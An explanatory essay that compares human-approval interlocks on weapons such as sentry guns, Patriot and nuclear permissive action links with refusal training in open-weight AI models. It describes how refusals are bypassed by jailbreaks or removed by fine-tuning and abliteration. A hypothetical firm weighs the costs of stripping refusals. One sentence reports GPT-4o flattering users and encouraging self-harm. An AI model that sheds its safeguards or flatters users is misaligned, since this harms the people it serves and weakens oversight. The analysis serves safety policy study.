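# Safety controls that their holders can cheaply remove: firing interlocks and refusal training compared

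## What is a removable safety control?

A removable safety control is a safeguard that the maker builds into a machine or program and that whoever has the product can remove. Examples include the guard switch on a factory press and the refusals of an AI model that anyone may download. Once the maker hands over the product, the control lasts only as long as the new owner leaves it alone or fails to remove it.

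The Super aEgis II is a gun turret that guards air bases and other sites. Its South Korean maker, DODAAM, originally designed it to find and shoot targets without an operator. Prospective buyers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's survey *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017). DODAAM then added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and give a manual command before the gun will fire. It also kept a mode with no human supervision, and customers could choose which mode to use. DODAAM said at the time that all of them had chosen the mode that requires an operator.

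DeepSeek V4-Pro is a Chinese language model that anyone can download. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave it a set of hacking tasks in 2026, it occasionally refused one, mostly when the task was to work out how a piece of software works internally. Like the turret, V4-Pro could do more than its controls allowed, and the testers got past its refusals with little effort. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* rates the model as about equal at such tasks to Opus 4.5, a closed model five months older.

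### Interlocks and approval

In the broad sense used here, a *safeguard* is any feature meant to keep people from using a system harmfully. The *holder* is whoever has the system and can alter it, such as an army, a factory, or a person who has downloaded a model. An *interlock* is a device or software that blocks an action until some condition holds. For example, an interlock can keep a press from closing while its guard is open. In a *human-approval interlock*, the condition is that a person approves the action.

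A gun with a human "in the loop" fires only if somebody approves the shot, while one with a human "on the loop" fires unless somebody stops it, so it has a supervisor but no approval interlock. Sources differ on which term fits Bullfrog, an anti-drone turret that the US Marine Corps has chosen. According to the technology site TechSpot, it finds and tracks targets by itself and then presents them to an operator for approval. Mathews (2025) likewise described a gun that aims so that a human can shoot. The defence publisher Janes, however, calls it fully autonomous, with a human on the loop. Both accounts could be right if the turret has several modes, as the Super aEgis II does.

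An approval interlock detects that someone pressed the button, but not whether that person thought about the decision. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, defines a human in the loop as one who reviews actions as well as approving them. The reviewing can fade while the approvals continue. TechSpot argues that the last press means little once software has selected, tracked and recommended the target. Approval that a person still gives but no longer bases on real judgement is *nominal approval*. The loss of judgement is hard to spot because the interlock still works exactly as its designers intended.

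### What refusal training changes

A language model consists largely of *weights*, often billions of numbers that determine what text it produces for a given input. Developers set them in stages. In pre-training, which takes the most computing power, the model learns patterns from an enormous body of text. Post-training then shapes how it behaves. *Fine-tuning* trains a finished model further on a small set of chosen examples. *Refusal training* teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and the model's *refusal rate* is the share of harmful test requests it declines. A model has *open weights* if its developer has published the weights, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. The developer may well keep the training text and code private.

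Refusal training comes late in a model's development and changes how the model behaves. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training and that developers find it hard to remove knowledge later. So a model that declines to explain how to make a poison generally still has whatever it learned about poisons. Refusal training has added a habit of refusing such requests. Calling the model "unwilling" is shorthand for that habit, which more training can change.

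Researchers measure a model's willingness to give dangerous help separately from its knowledge of dangerous subjects. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much dangerous help a model would give in practice by multiplying the rate at which it complies with dangerous requests by its accuracy on test questions about dangerous subjects. A knowledgeable model that always refuses scores zero, and so does a model that always complies but gets every answer wrong. The first is less safe in a holder's hands, because the holder has to change a habit to make it dangerous, whereas the second also lacks knowledge that the holder would have to supply. *Data filtering*, which leaves dangerous material out of the text a model first trains on, aims to keep the model ignorant rather than make it refuse.

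The turret's interlock resembles refusal training in that it blocks only the last step, firing, and leaves the sensors, aim and ammunition unchanged.

### Removal and bypass

Removing a safety control disables it until someone restores it, while bypassing it defeats it once and leaves it in place. An officer who switches a turret to its unsupervised mode has removed the approval interlock. A soldier who fires with a colleague's password has only bypassed it, since the next soldier must still enter a password.

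The usual way to bypass a model's safeguards is *jailbreaking*, which means writing a prompt that gets a harmful answer despite them. AISI's testers also bypassed V4-Pro's refusals without removing them, since the weights were the same afterwards. To remove refusals, a holder alters the weights, either by fine-tuning or by *abliteration*, which means editing the weights directly without further training. Both methods produce a *stripped model*, a copy whose refusals are gone. Casper and colleagues note that jailbreaks threaten open and closed models alike, while open models are also exposed to direct tampering with their weights.

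Someone who wants one forbidden answer may need only a bypass, but removal works better for someone who wants thousands, because the work is done once and every later request goes through. A company that hosts a model can also repair a weakness after users discover a jailbreak, but it cannot repair a copy on somebody else's computer with its refusal training removed.

### Controls that stay with the supplier

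Some safeguards stay with the developer and are never handed to the holder. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it, screen requests and answers with classifiers (programs that flag harmful text), and ban users. AISI points out that these safeguards all depend on control over access, so a developer who publishes the weights can no longer apply them to everyone. The developer can still publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues call such filters trivial for a user to disable.

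Dombrowski and colleagues sort safeguards by how much control the developer must keep over the environment the model runs in. Access restrictions and input and output filters work only if users have to reach the model through the developer. Trained refusals and gaps in the model's knowledge are part of the model itself, so anyone who downloads it gets them too. Open models therefore rely heavily on refusal training, because they have little other protection apart from what they never learned.

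Releasing a model's weights also ends the supplier's ability to withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which runs on its own servers, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It couldn't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that, by Casper and colleagues' count, people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but existing copies would keep working.

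Some suppliers of hosted models let customers fine-tune a model on the supplier's servers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that this can also override the model's safeguards. But the supplier still runs the altered model and can switch it off.

A turret that an army buys outright is more like a downloaded AI model than a hosted one, because the maker is not involved when the army chooses the turret's mode. The military equivalent of a hosted model's filter would be a code that someone outside the gun crew keeps and can refuse to give them.

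### When a holder takes a control out

A simple piece of accounting helps to set a gun beside a model. A holder has reason to remove a control when

**B > C + L + pF**

B is the benefit the holder expects from removing the control. C is the money, time and skill needed to remove it. L is the value of any useful function lost with the control. The last term is the expected penalty, where p is the chance that somebody finds out and F is the holder's resulting loss, whether from a fine, a lost contract or a ruined career. B, C, L and F must be in the same unit and cover the same period.

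A hypothetical firm uses an open model to test other companies' network security. The model's refusals waste staff time, and removing them would be worth $3,000 a year to the firm. A contractor would do it for $400, and the altered model would make more mistakes, which would cost $600. The firm estimates a 2 per cent chance that a client will find out and cancel a $50,000 contract, so pF is 0.02 × $50,000, or $1,000. The right-hand side totals $2,000, which is less than $3,000, so the firm removes the refusals. If that chance were 5 per cent, pF would be $2,500 and the total would be $3,500, so the firm would keep them.

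Suppose the firm then posts its stripped copy online, and a smaller competitor finds it. The competitor faces the same L, p and F, but would gain only $1,800. If it had to remove the control itself, its total cost would be $2,000, which is more than it would gain. Because the first firm has already done that work, C drops to roughly nothing and the total falls to $1,600. The competitor therefore switches, even though it is no more skilled or reckless than before.

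The inequality is a tool for comparison, not an empirical law. Real holders misjudge p, act out of habit or loyalty, and seldom assign values to any of these terms. Some removals involve no decision. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. The inequality also has no term for the people whom the gun or the model might hurt. Their losses count only to the extent that a court, a commander or a customer turns them into F, or that the holder cares about them.

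Even so, the terms help distinguish remedies that are easily confused. *Tamper resistance*, which is how much effort a safeguard can withstand from a holder trying to remove it, raises C. Tying the safeguard to something the holder needs raises L. Together, C and L make up the *removal cost*. Inspection raises p, and law raises F. Data filtering lowers B, because removing the refusals from a model that knows little about a dangerous subject yields little.

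### Five points of comparison

Human-approval interlocks and refusal training can be compared by how much removing them costs, how much skill it takes, how much function the system loses, how visible the removal is, and whether one removal works for a single unit or for every copy.

Interlocks and refusals may differ most in L, the function a holder loses by removing them. The Super aEgis II got its approval mode because customers wanted one. Such sentry guns recognise people mainly by heat and movement and, as SIPRI notes, cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. An army that removes the operator gains speed but loses the one part of the system that might catch such an error. Refusals mostly protect people other than the holder. For a holder who wants the forbidden answer, L is only the damage that removal does to the model's other abilities. A company that offers a chatbot to the public is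 an exception, because it has its own reasons to keep the refusals.

The removal of either control is hard to detect. An officer can look up which mode a turret is in, but an outsider watching it fire can't tell whether anyone approved the shot. Tse and colleagues write that developers of open models can neither monitor what people do with the weights nor trace a misuse back to its source. Removal becomes visible when people publish the modified model, and Casper and colleagues report thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

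The resources and skill needed to remove a safety control depend on the holder. On a turret with a built-in unsupervised mode, removal may require only the authority to change a setting. For models, Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups of holders: ordinary users who leave the weights alone, skilled developers with a single machine and public tools, professional engineering teams, and actors with resources like those of the original developer. They consider the transfer of models between these groups more important than the ability of any one group, because a capable team can remove a model's safeguards and release it to people who couldn't have removed them themselves. This spread is more limited for the largest open models, which take substantial computing power and expertise to run, let alone retrain. For those models, Tse and colleagues expect the danger to come mainly from well-resourced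 actors.

Reach affects how to interpret the cost of removal, C. If each gun's interlock has to be removed separately, removing the interlocks on *n* guns costs *n* times C. If *n* people share one stripped model, the cost per person is C divided by *n*, which becomes small with enough users even if C is large. An army can reduce its cost per gun by loading one software change onto every turret it owns, but that change affects only those turrets, while anyone with the hardware to run it can use a shared copy of a stripped model.

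## How is human approval built into weapons, and how is it switched off?

Shooting at aircraft, drones or people takes five steps: detecting an object, classifying it, aiming, getting approval and firing. A soldier with a rifle does all five. On many modern weapons, a machine does every step except approval. How easily an army can remove the approval step depends mostly on how much of the other work the machine already does.

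### From detection to firing

Air defence systems have the longest history of automation. SIPRI traces automatic ones back to the Mark 56, an American system from the Second World War, and in 2017 it counted at least 89 countries that owned them.

A radar detects objects by the signals that bounce off them. Classifying those objects can be simple. The computer of the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects warships, checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its path leads to the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects within a set range of speeds, which the crew can adjust. Larger missile systems often also send out an "identification, friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. An answer shows that an aircraft is friendly, but an aircraft that doesn't answer may be a friendly one with a broken transmitter. If several objects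 count as threats, the computer ranks them and works out where to point the weapon.

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, reports that operators help judge whether an object is a threat and, in manual mode, also authorise the launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets its preset criteria unless somebody stops it.

The weapon's computer finishes its calculations before approval is needed. Approval is one more input that the software either waits for or proceeds without, which is why it is often a mode setting. A remotely controlled gun that a soldier aims through a camera is different because the soldier also finds and classifies the targets. To remove the soldier, an army would first have to add software that could do both.

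Designers can also require human approval by leaving the targeting system unconnected to the trigger. In 2019 the US Army was building an experimental turret called ATLAS, which would find targets, judge whether they were hostile and aim a 50mm cannon. The news site Breaking Defense reported that ATLAS would have no physical connection to the trigger, so a person would have to fire. To remove human approval, someone would have to build that connection. But Bruce Jette, then the Army's head of acquisition, was already considering a later version in which an officer would approve a whole group of targets at once, which would need an automatic trigger. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Jette wanted to first develop a system that could select targets and fire without people, and then add an interface for any safety concerns.

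Some weapons have no approval step. Active protection systems shoot down rockets and missiles just before they hit a tank. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launches it from at least 400 metres away. Nobody could approve a shot that quickly, so the crew decides only whether to turn the system on.

### Sentry guns

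Besides its approval and unsupervised modes, the Super aEgis II has a third mode, in which the gun fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. DODAAM's original design included a speech system to question and warn people who approached. *Super aEgis II Robot*, an Army Guide specification sheet, lists "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety" among the turret's features, so autonomous firing was a selling point.

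The claim that customers asked for the safeguards comes from a July 2015 BBC article, which SIPRI cites. SIPRI also cites the article for DODAAM's statement that every user had chosen the approval mode. SIPRI's survey documents that statement, now more than eleven years old, but not how the buyers, who reportedly include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, ran their guns. SIPRI does not specify which officer may change the mode, whether that takes a second password, or how long it takes.

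Sources disagree on whether Samsung's SGR-A1, another South Korean sentry gun, had an automatic mode. SIPRI reports that the gun could only alert an operator, who then took control, and that each gun needed at least two people, an operator and a commander. Hall (2015), in *5 weapons that don’t need a human to pull the trigger*, wrote that its operators could switch it to automatic. Removing human approval would have taken only a switch if Hall was right but engineering work if SIPRI was, and the gun would look the same from outside in either case.

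### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

The US Navy has used the Phalanx gun since 1980, recently against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) by Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons, an operator normally controls the gun directly and can switch it to automatic when there are more incoming threats than a person can track and engage. SIPRI, however, assumes that guns of this type, as a ship's last line of defence, normally run in automatic mode with a supervisor. The British government told Parliament in 2014, in an answer that Bode and Watts quote, that a human must authorise the Phalanx to fire.

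These accounts are compatible if "authorise" can mean turning on the automatic mode. One decision then covers every object that meets the criteria until someone turns the mode off. Operators can switch modes during an attack as part of the gun's normal use.

Aegis links a warship's radars, computers and missiles. SIPRI reports that crews use its fully automatic mode only for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, but Breaking Defense notes that in this mode Aegis could also shoot down crewed aircraft. Pilots' safety therefore depends partly on a rule about when to use the mode, which a captain can break or relax without changing the software.

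Patriot is a ground-based missile system used against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In its approval mode, an operator must approve every launch and can also step in at one or more earlier points. In its automatic mode, the crew supervises and can abort an attack. The choice of mode depends on the kind of threat, how close it is and the circumstances of the operation. SIPRI's survey states that a commander decides whether to activate an air defence system, but it does not specify who may change a Patriot battery's mode.

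### Bullfrog

The US Marine Corps chose Bullfrog in July 2026. Military Times (2026) reported that the Marines would add it to L-MADIS, an anti-drone system on two light vehicles that relies heavily on electronic warfare. The Army and Navy already use Bullfrog. Its maker, Allen Control Systems, says shooting down a drone can cost as little as $10, because the weapon is an ordinary machine gun on a robotic mount.

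Bullfrog's operator approves a shot by confirming the target that the software presents, either from inside the vehicle or from a remote console. In a firearms blog post, *Marine Corps Pairs Autonomous M240 Turret w/ Expeditionary Air Defense*, Eric B describes an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode but adds that a human authorises every engagement. If so, it is unclear what the autonomous mode adds. It might automate only the search and the aiming, or it might be able to fire without approval but be forbidden to do so by Marine Corps rules. In the second case, removing approval would take little more than a change of rules.

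The approval matters more because the gun may have few other safeguards. TechSpot points out that company footage shows the turret switching from aerial objects to targets on the ground, with no visible software protection against selecting people. Neither the Marines nor the maker has announced who may change the mode. The $6.2 million contract covers a prototype for L-MADIS, so it doesn't indicate what removing the approval would cost.

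### What removal would cost

No public study estimates the cost, C, of removing human approval from any of these weapons, but their documented modes allow a rough inference. Where the maker has included an automatic mode, the customer has already paid for it, so C consists only of an order and perhaps some training. This is clearly true of the Phalanx and probably true of the Super aEgis II, Aegis and Patriot. None of the descriptions mentions a code held by someone outside the unit, of the kind used for nuclear weapons.

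For weapons without such a mode, the best public evidence is a remark by Robert Testa, an engineer who led technical work on remote weapons at the US Army's Picatinny Arsenal. He said in *Remote lethality* (Lopez, 2014) that the Army could "easily" enable its remote weapons to aim and engage targets autonomously, but he gave no figure in hours or dollars. He also said that the sensors and processors of the time would offer little or no assurance about what the gun was shooting at. By this account, C was already low in 2014, but the lost function, L, was very high because only the operator could reliably recognise a target.

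Machines have since improved at the operator's other tasks. *BAE Systems tests autonomous weapon control on retrofitted fast boat* (Bahtic, 2026) describes a trial in which the company fitted its Nautomate control system to a 14-metre boat that was not designed for autonomy. In one scenario, the boat patrolled an area, identified a simulated threat by itself and chased it. In another, a person identified the threat and authorised the attack, and the system hit the target from about a kilometre away. A former Royal Marine who operated the same kind of weapon manually had to get within about 500 metres for comparable results. This was the company's own demonstration against simulated threats, and telling a hostile boat from a fishing boat in a crowded strait is much harder. Still, the person only had to identify the target and approve the attack, and in the first scenario the system did some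 of the identification too.

Because C is so low, whether B > C + L + pF holds depends on the other terms. An army keeps human approval because it values the operator's judgement or because officers expect punishment for dropping it, and hardly ever because the switch is hard to reach. The benefit of dropping it, B, can rise greatly during a battle.

### Speed, jamming and too few operators

The Rapier, a British air defence missile, takes six seconds from detecting a target to launch, according to SIPRI. For the Russian Tor-M1, Bode and Watts give as little as eight seconds from identification to launch. An operator has to decide within those few seconds. Competition adds to the pressure on human control. Breaking Defense recounts that Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer under President Obama, suggested publicly that the United States might have to take slow-thinking humans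 out of its weapons controls if its adversaries did.

Jamming creates a different problem because it blocks the radio link that carries human approval. A remotely piloted drone uses this link to send video to its pilot and receive commands, and a jammer drowns out both signals. Horowitz argues that the war in Ukraine showed why armies need AI-enabled weapons, since electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones.

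Designers have to decide what a weapon does when its link to the operator fails. The Army engineers described in Lopez designed the gun to stop what it is doing and start nothing new. Israel's Trophy, an active protection system, also reportedly shuts down if it is on an unmanned vehicle that loses contact with its operator. Stopping is the safest choice for bystanders, but it lets an enemy with a good jammer disarm the weapon. An optical fibre between operator and weapon would avoid the jamming, but the cable's length limits how far the vehicle can go. The Picatinny team was working on both fibre and radio links.

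The other solution is to let the weapon continue on its own when the link fails. If a pilot has already picked the target and the drone flies the last stretch by itself, a person has approved the target but can no longer call off the attack. If the drone looks for its own target, nobody has approved that target. Reports of "autonomous drones" in Ukraine are often unclear about which kind they mean. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) reported that autonomous drones there could target people but that, for the moment, a human directed them to do so.

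Jamming also affects which weapons the defender needs. L-MADIS uses electronic warfare first, and Eric B explains that Bullfrog is for drones that jamming fails to stop, including autonomous ones that fly without a radio link. Better jamming gives attackers more reason to build such drones, which makes the defence more dependent on fast guns.

Another problem is the shortage of people to approve shots when cheap drones arrive in large numbers. Military Times puts the price of an Iranian Shahed at around $35,000, against around $4 million for some of the interceptors that American forces have fired at them. Killing a drone for $10 solves the cost problem, but somebody still has to approve each kill. In the 2019 interview with Breaking Defense, Jette imagined one person in charge of a platoon of unmanned guns. The system might propose five targets, the person would approve the list, and the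 gun would engage them in sequence.

Human approval can limit how many targets a gun stops. In a hypothetical example, a swarm of drones flies at 50 metres a second towards a gun with a range of 800 metres, like Bullfrog's, so the drones reach the gun 16 seconds after coming into range. The gun takes 2 seconds to shoot down each drone. The operator takes 4 seconds to examine and approve each target, and can examine the next one while the gun is firing. The gun shoots down drones at 6, 10 and 14 seconds, so it stops three. Without approval it could stop eight. An operator with four such guns could still stop only three, whereas four guns in automatic mode could stop 32.

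The operator can also speed things up without changing the mode. Approving every target after half a second, without really looking, brings the total for one gun back up to seven. The interlock still works and a human still approves every shot, but the unit regains nearly all the speed that the automatic mode would give. A unit under pressure to drop approval can therefore end up keeping it in name only.

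### When approval becomes nominal

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. In findings published in 2004, a British military board of inquiry concluded that the criteria for that classification were too broad for the threat Iraq posed. The jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was also not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and to trust the system. The board thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

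Ten days later a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and reported in 2005 that the system had been largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

The Tornado's case closely fits the definition of nominal approval, because a crew decided to fire but their decision mostly repeated the computer's. Approval adds safety only insofar as the person can catch the machine's errors. If a computer wrongly marks one friendly aircraft in 100 as a threat and the operator catches nine out of ten of these errors, the battery fires on one friendly aircraft in 1,000. If the operator accepts whatever is on the screen, it fires on one in 100, as it would in automatic mode. Psychologists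 call the tendency to accept a computer's output without question *automation bias*.

People can also make mistakes by departing from what the machine shows. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed the 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats, believed it was a fighter jet descending towards them. Bode and Watts trace part of the confusion to the display. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a Navy plane landing on a carrier, and the captain did not know this. The decision to fire came only four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate without Aegis, had the same radar data but did not fire, because the aircraft was not behaving like a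 combat plane.

The Vincennes crew used their judgement, so their approval was not nominal in the strict sense, but the case weakens the assumption that a person who thinks hard about a shot will get it right. Bode and Watts list three things an operator needs: an understanding of how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, enough knowledge of the situation, and the ability to question the machine's choices. An interlock cannot check for any of these. The Patriot crew fell short mainly in their ability to question the machine, and the Vincennes crew in their knowledge of the situation. The crew that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 probably also knew too little about the situation, since their missile launcher was operating without the command and radar vehicles that normally accompany it.

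Bode and Watts conclude that automation has left air defence operators with jobs that are small but impossibly complex, and that better training will not fully solve this. Horowitz disagrees that a person must judge each shot. On this view, a commander who authorises the use of a Phalanx and an operator who switches it to automatic have both exercised human judgement, and US policy requires no more than that. The disagreement is about whether a decision made in advance can stand in for one made about a particular target. It can when nearly everything that will meet the system's firing criteria is a real threat, as with fast objects heading straight for a warship far out at sea. It works much less well near an airport, where an airliner will sometimes fit the criteria. SIPRI found a similar distinction between versions of the Phalanx. The land version can engage only incoming projectiles,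 while the naval one can also fire at boats, apparently because mistakes are more likely to hurt bystanders on land.

Human control is at least as vulnerable when a person supervises the weapon but does not have to approve each shot. *Compliance by Design II*, an article from West Point's Lieber Institute, warns that having a human "on the loop" in this way does not guarantee sustained, meaningful judgement. A supervisor who has watched a gun operate correctly a thousand times has little reason to stay alert.

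### Why commanders often want approval

Despite these pressures, many buyers ask for a human approval step. Fortem Technologies, a Utah company, makes the DroneHunter, which chases other drones and catches them in a net. Once a person authorises the hunt, the drone carries it out on its own. Fortem's chief technology officer, Adam Robertson, told Undark that "without exception, our customers want a human in that loop". DODAAM reported much the same about the buyers of its turret.

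Militaries have practical reasons to keep a person in charge of firing. A gun can shoot down its own side's aircraft by mistake, and the people most at risk from a turret's errors on an air base are the soldiers who work there. Commanders also want to save ammunition. A false alarm that launches a $4 million interceptor wastes the money and leaves one fewer interceptor for the next attack. This reason weakens as shots get cheaper, and at $10 a kill it almost disappears. A force that has replaced missiles with machine guns has therefore lost one of its incentives to keep a person in charge, although friendly fire is as harmful as before.

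SIPRI found that military personnel often distrust the safety and reliability of autonomous systems, and that some see these systems as a threat to their professional ethos. In the inequality, these people put a high value on L.

The evidence for this preference is limited because Robertson and DODAAM were describing customers to journalists, and a company that sells weapons has good reason to stress that people stay in control of them. Buyers may also want something different under attack than when they sign a contract. The US military long avoided putting active protection systems on its tanks, partly because it feared they would hurt civilians and friendly troops. By 2019, after anti-tank missiles had spread to more armed groups and worries about Russia had grown, the Army was installing two Israeli systems that fire without human approval, Breaking Defense reported.

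## Can a weapon be locked against its own operators?

An army can switch off a turret's approval step because its own people have everything they need to do it. For nuclear weapons, by contrast, American engineers developed the *permissive action link* (PAL), a coded lock inside the weapon that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. The soldiers who guard the weapon don't have the code and must get it from someone higher up.

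### Why the United States locked its weapons

In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a senior staff member of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited NATO bases with members of Congress. At one in West Germany, he saw American nuclear bombs on German fighter-bombers. Burr (2014), describing a film by the weapons engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, reports that the German pilots had virtual control of the bombs. Agnew asked the young American soldier guarding the bombs what he would do if the pilots ran out to take off without permission. The soldier was unsure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs.

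President Kennedy wondered whether such arrangements were legal. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to lock them.

American units in Europe were also a worry because some had small nuclear weapons near West Germany's eastern border, where an invading army could quickly overrun them. The enemy might capture a weapon, or a desperate junior officer might fire one without permission. In *The secret code is 00000000*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, the computer scientist Bellovin (2004) says PALs addressed these dangers and had nothing to do with rogue launch officers at American missile bases.

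In May 1962 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four things a lock might do: stop one mentally ill person, satisfy the legal and political need for American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis, or make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it. Wiesner expected the available equipment to stop the lone individual and deter troops from unauthorised use. To make a seized weapon useless, engineers would have to develop one that destroyed itself if somebody tried to bypass the lock.

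The estimated cost of installing the locks ranged from $2.9 million for allied missiles and aircraft on quick alert to about $23 million for all the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO in Europe. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy chose the largest programme.

According to Common Dreams (2014), the American military disliked the idea because it feared that locks would make the weapons less reliable. Bellovin's history of PALs, on a Columbia University website, says the military changed its mind because locks let commanders spread weapons out in a crisis, making them harder to destroy or capture, and still control their use. In the inequality B > C + L + pF, the freedom to spread weapons out is part of L, because a military that gave up the locks would lose it.

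Even so, installation was slow. In 1974, during an armed conflict between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the US defense secretary learned that many of the smaller weapons still had no PALs. Some commanders in those countries wanted the weapons. Installing the remaining PALs took two more years, and in 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had only mechanical locks.

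### How the lock works

The earliest locks were three-digit combination locks. Some blocked the space for a part the weapon needed to fire, and others interrupted a circuit. Later PALs were electromechanical or electronic, with codes of up to 12 digits. Two people could each hold half of a code, so neither could unlock the weapon alone.

Newer PALs also limit the number of wrong tries, though the real limits are not public. A six-digit code has a million possibilities, so if a lock allowed ten guesses, a thief would have one chance in 100,000 of opening it.

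A good code does not help if someone can bypass the lock. Engineers first attached PALs to the weapon's electrical circuits, but they soon judged this too easy to defeat and moved the lock deep inside the weapon. In 1961, scientists at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, began designing a system that would disable the weapon if anyone tampered with the lock, and by 1964 they had shown that it could work. A weapon disabled this way has to go back to the factory.

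The effect on a thief's decision is easy to calculate. If tampering ruins the weapon with probability *q*, the expected benefit falls from B to (1 − *q*)B, and tampering pays only when

**(1 − q)B > C + L + pF**

Suppose a working weapon would be worth $100 million to the thief, and *q* is 0.99. The expected benefit is then $1 million, and the thief should give up if the costs on the right-hand side exceed that. A lock can also deter the theft itself. During the early debates, an American official named Pender, quoted by OpEdNews, pointed out that a lock could not prevent a seizure but would probably remove "the primary motive" for one.

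How well PALs would hold against a capable enemy is uncertain. The Columbia page quotes a 1987 book by Peter Stein and Peter Feaver, who reported a belief that even someone with the weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set it off without the code. But such confidence comes mainly from people close to the weapons programme, and there seems to be no public case of a thief or rogue unit trying to get past a PAL. The nearest thing to a test came when the Soviet Union collapsed, leaving Ukraine with the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile while Russia controlled the codes and the command system. Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons in 1994, so nobody found out whether its engineers could have got past the locks.

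### Protection against accidents

Nuclear weapons also contain *strong links* and *weak links*, which prevent accidental explosions. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* describes a barrier around the detonation system that keeps out stray electricity. A strong link is a switch in that barrier that closes only when it receives a particular signal. A weak link is a part that fails under less heat or force than would break the barrier. One example is a component that melts in a fire, leaving the weapon unable to detonate.

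Designers aim for less than one chance in 1,000 that an accident will close a strong link. With two independent links, the chance that an accident will close both is less than one in a million. The 1961 crash of a B-52 bomber in North Carolina shows why designers want several protections, since it triggered all but one of the safety mechanisms in one of the plane's bombs.

A strong link does not stop an operator who wants to use the weapon. It closes when it receives a long signal pattern that lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce by chance. The pattern is usually not secret, because secrecy would add no protection against lightning. The code for a permissive action link (PAL) has to be secret because it must stop people, who can learn or steal a code.

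The guard switch on a factory press is closer to a strong link than to a PAL, because it protects a careless worker very well but does little to stop a factory owner who wants to remove it.

### The eight zeros

A code protects a weapon from its crew only if the crew doesn't have it. The best-known dispute about this concerns Minuteman, the American missile kept ready in underground silos. Kennedy's 1962 order did not cover Minuteman, and in August 1963 the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* postponed a decision on locks until a feasibility report was ready. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary at the time, later said he had personally made sure the missiles got locks.

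Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, told McNamara that the locks had been installed but that everyone knew the combination. McNamara replied that he was "absolutely shocked and outraged". According to *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004), Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that ran the missiles, had set every lock to 00000000. As part of the launch checklist, crews had to make sure that nobody had accidentally dialled in anything else. Blair attributes this to the command worrying less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock delaying an authorised one.

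After the story spread in the press, a committee of the House of Representatives asked the Air Force whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports the answer, which was that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. (Enabling a missile makes it ready to accept a launch command.)

Blair (2015) responded with the Air Force's own documents. Under a 1973 technical manual, the code switches were normally set to 00000000. The launch checklist had no step for entering a code, and a crew member enabled the missiles by turning a switch. According to Strategic Air Command's declassified history for 1977, the command removed the enable code from the launch control centres so that crews would have to receive it with their launch orders. A 1978 manual added a step for entering an unlock code.

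Before 1977 the crew had the code in the room with them, so it could not stop them, whatever the digits were. The manual shows that zeros were the normal setting. The claim that the switches would have stayed at zero during a launch rests on Blair's memory and on the checklist, which fits his account well. The Air Force's denial might be true in a narrow sense, since no crew has launched a Minuteman in war, but it does not explain the documents.

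Launching still took two people, because the keys were too far apart for one person to turn both. Bellovin also points out that the Minuteman lock was part of the launch equipment, not the warhead, so it was not a PAL in the strict sense. The zeros are therefore not evidence that the locks inside the bombs in Europe were useless.

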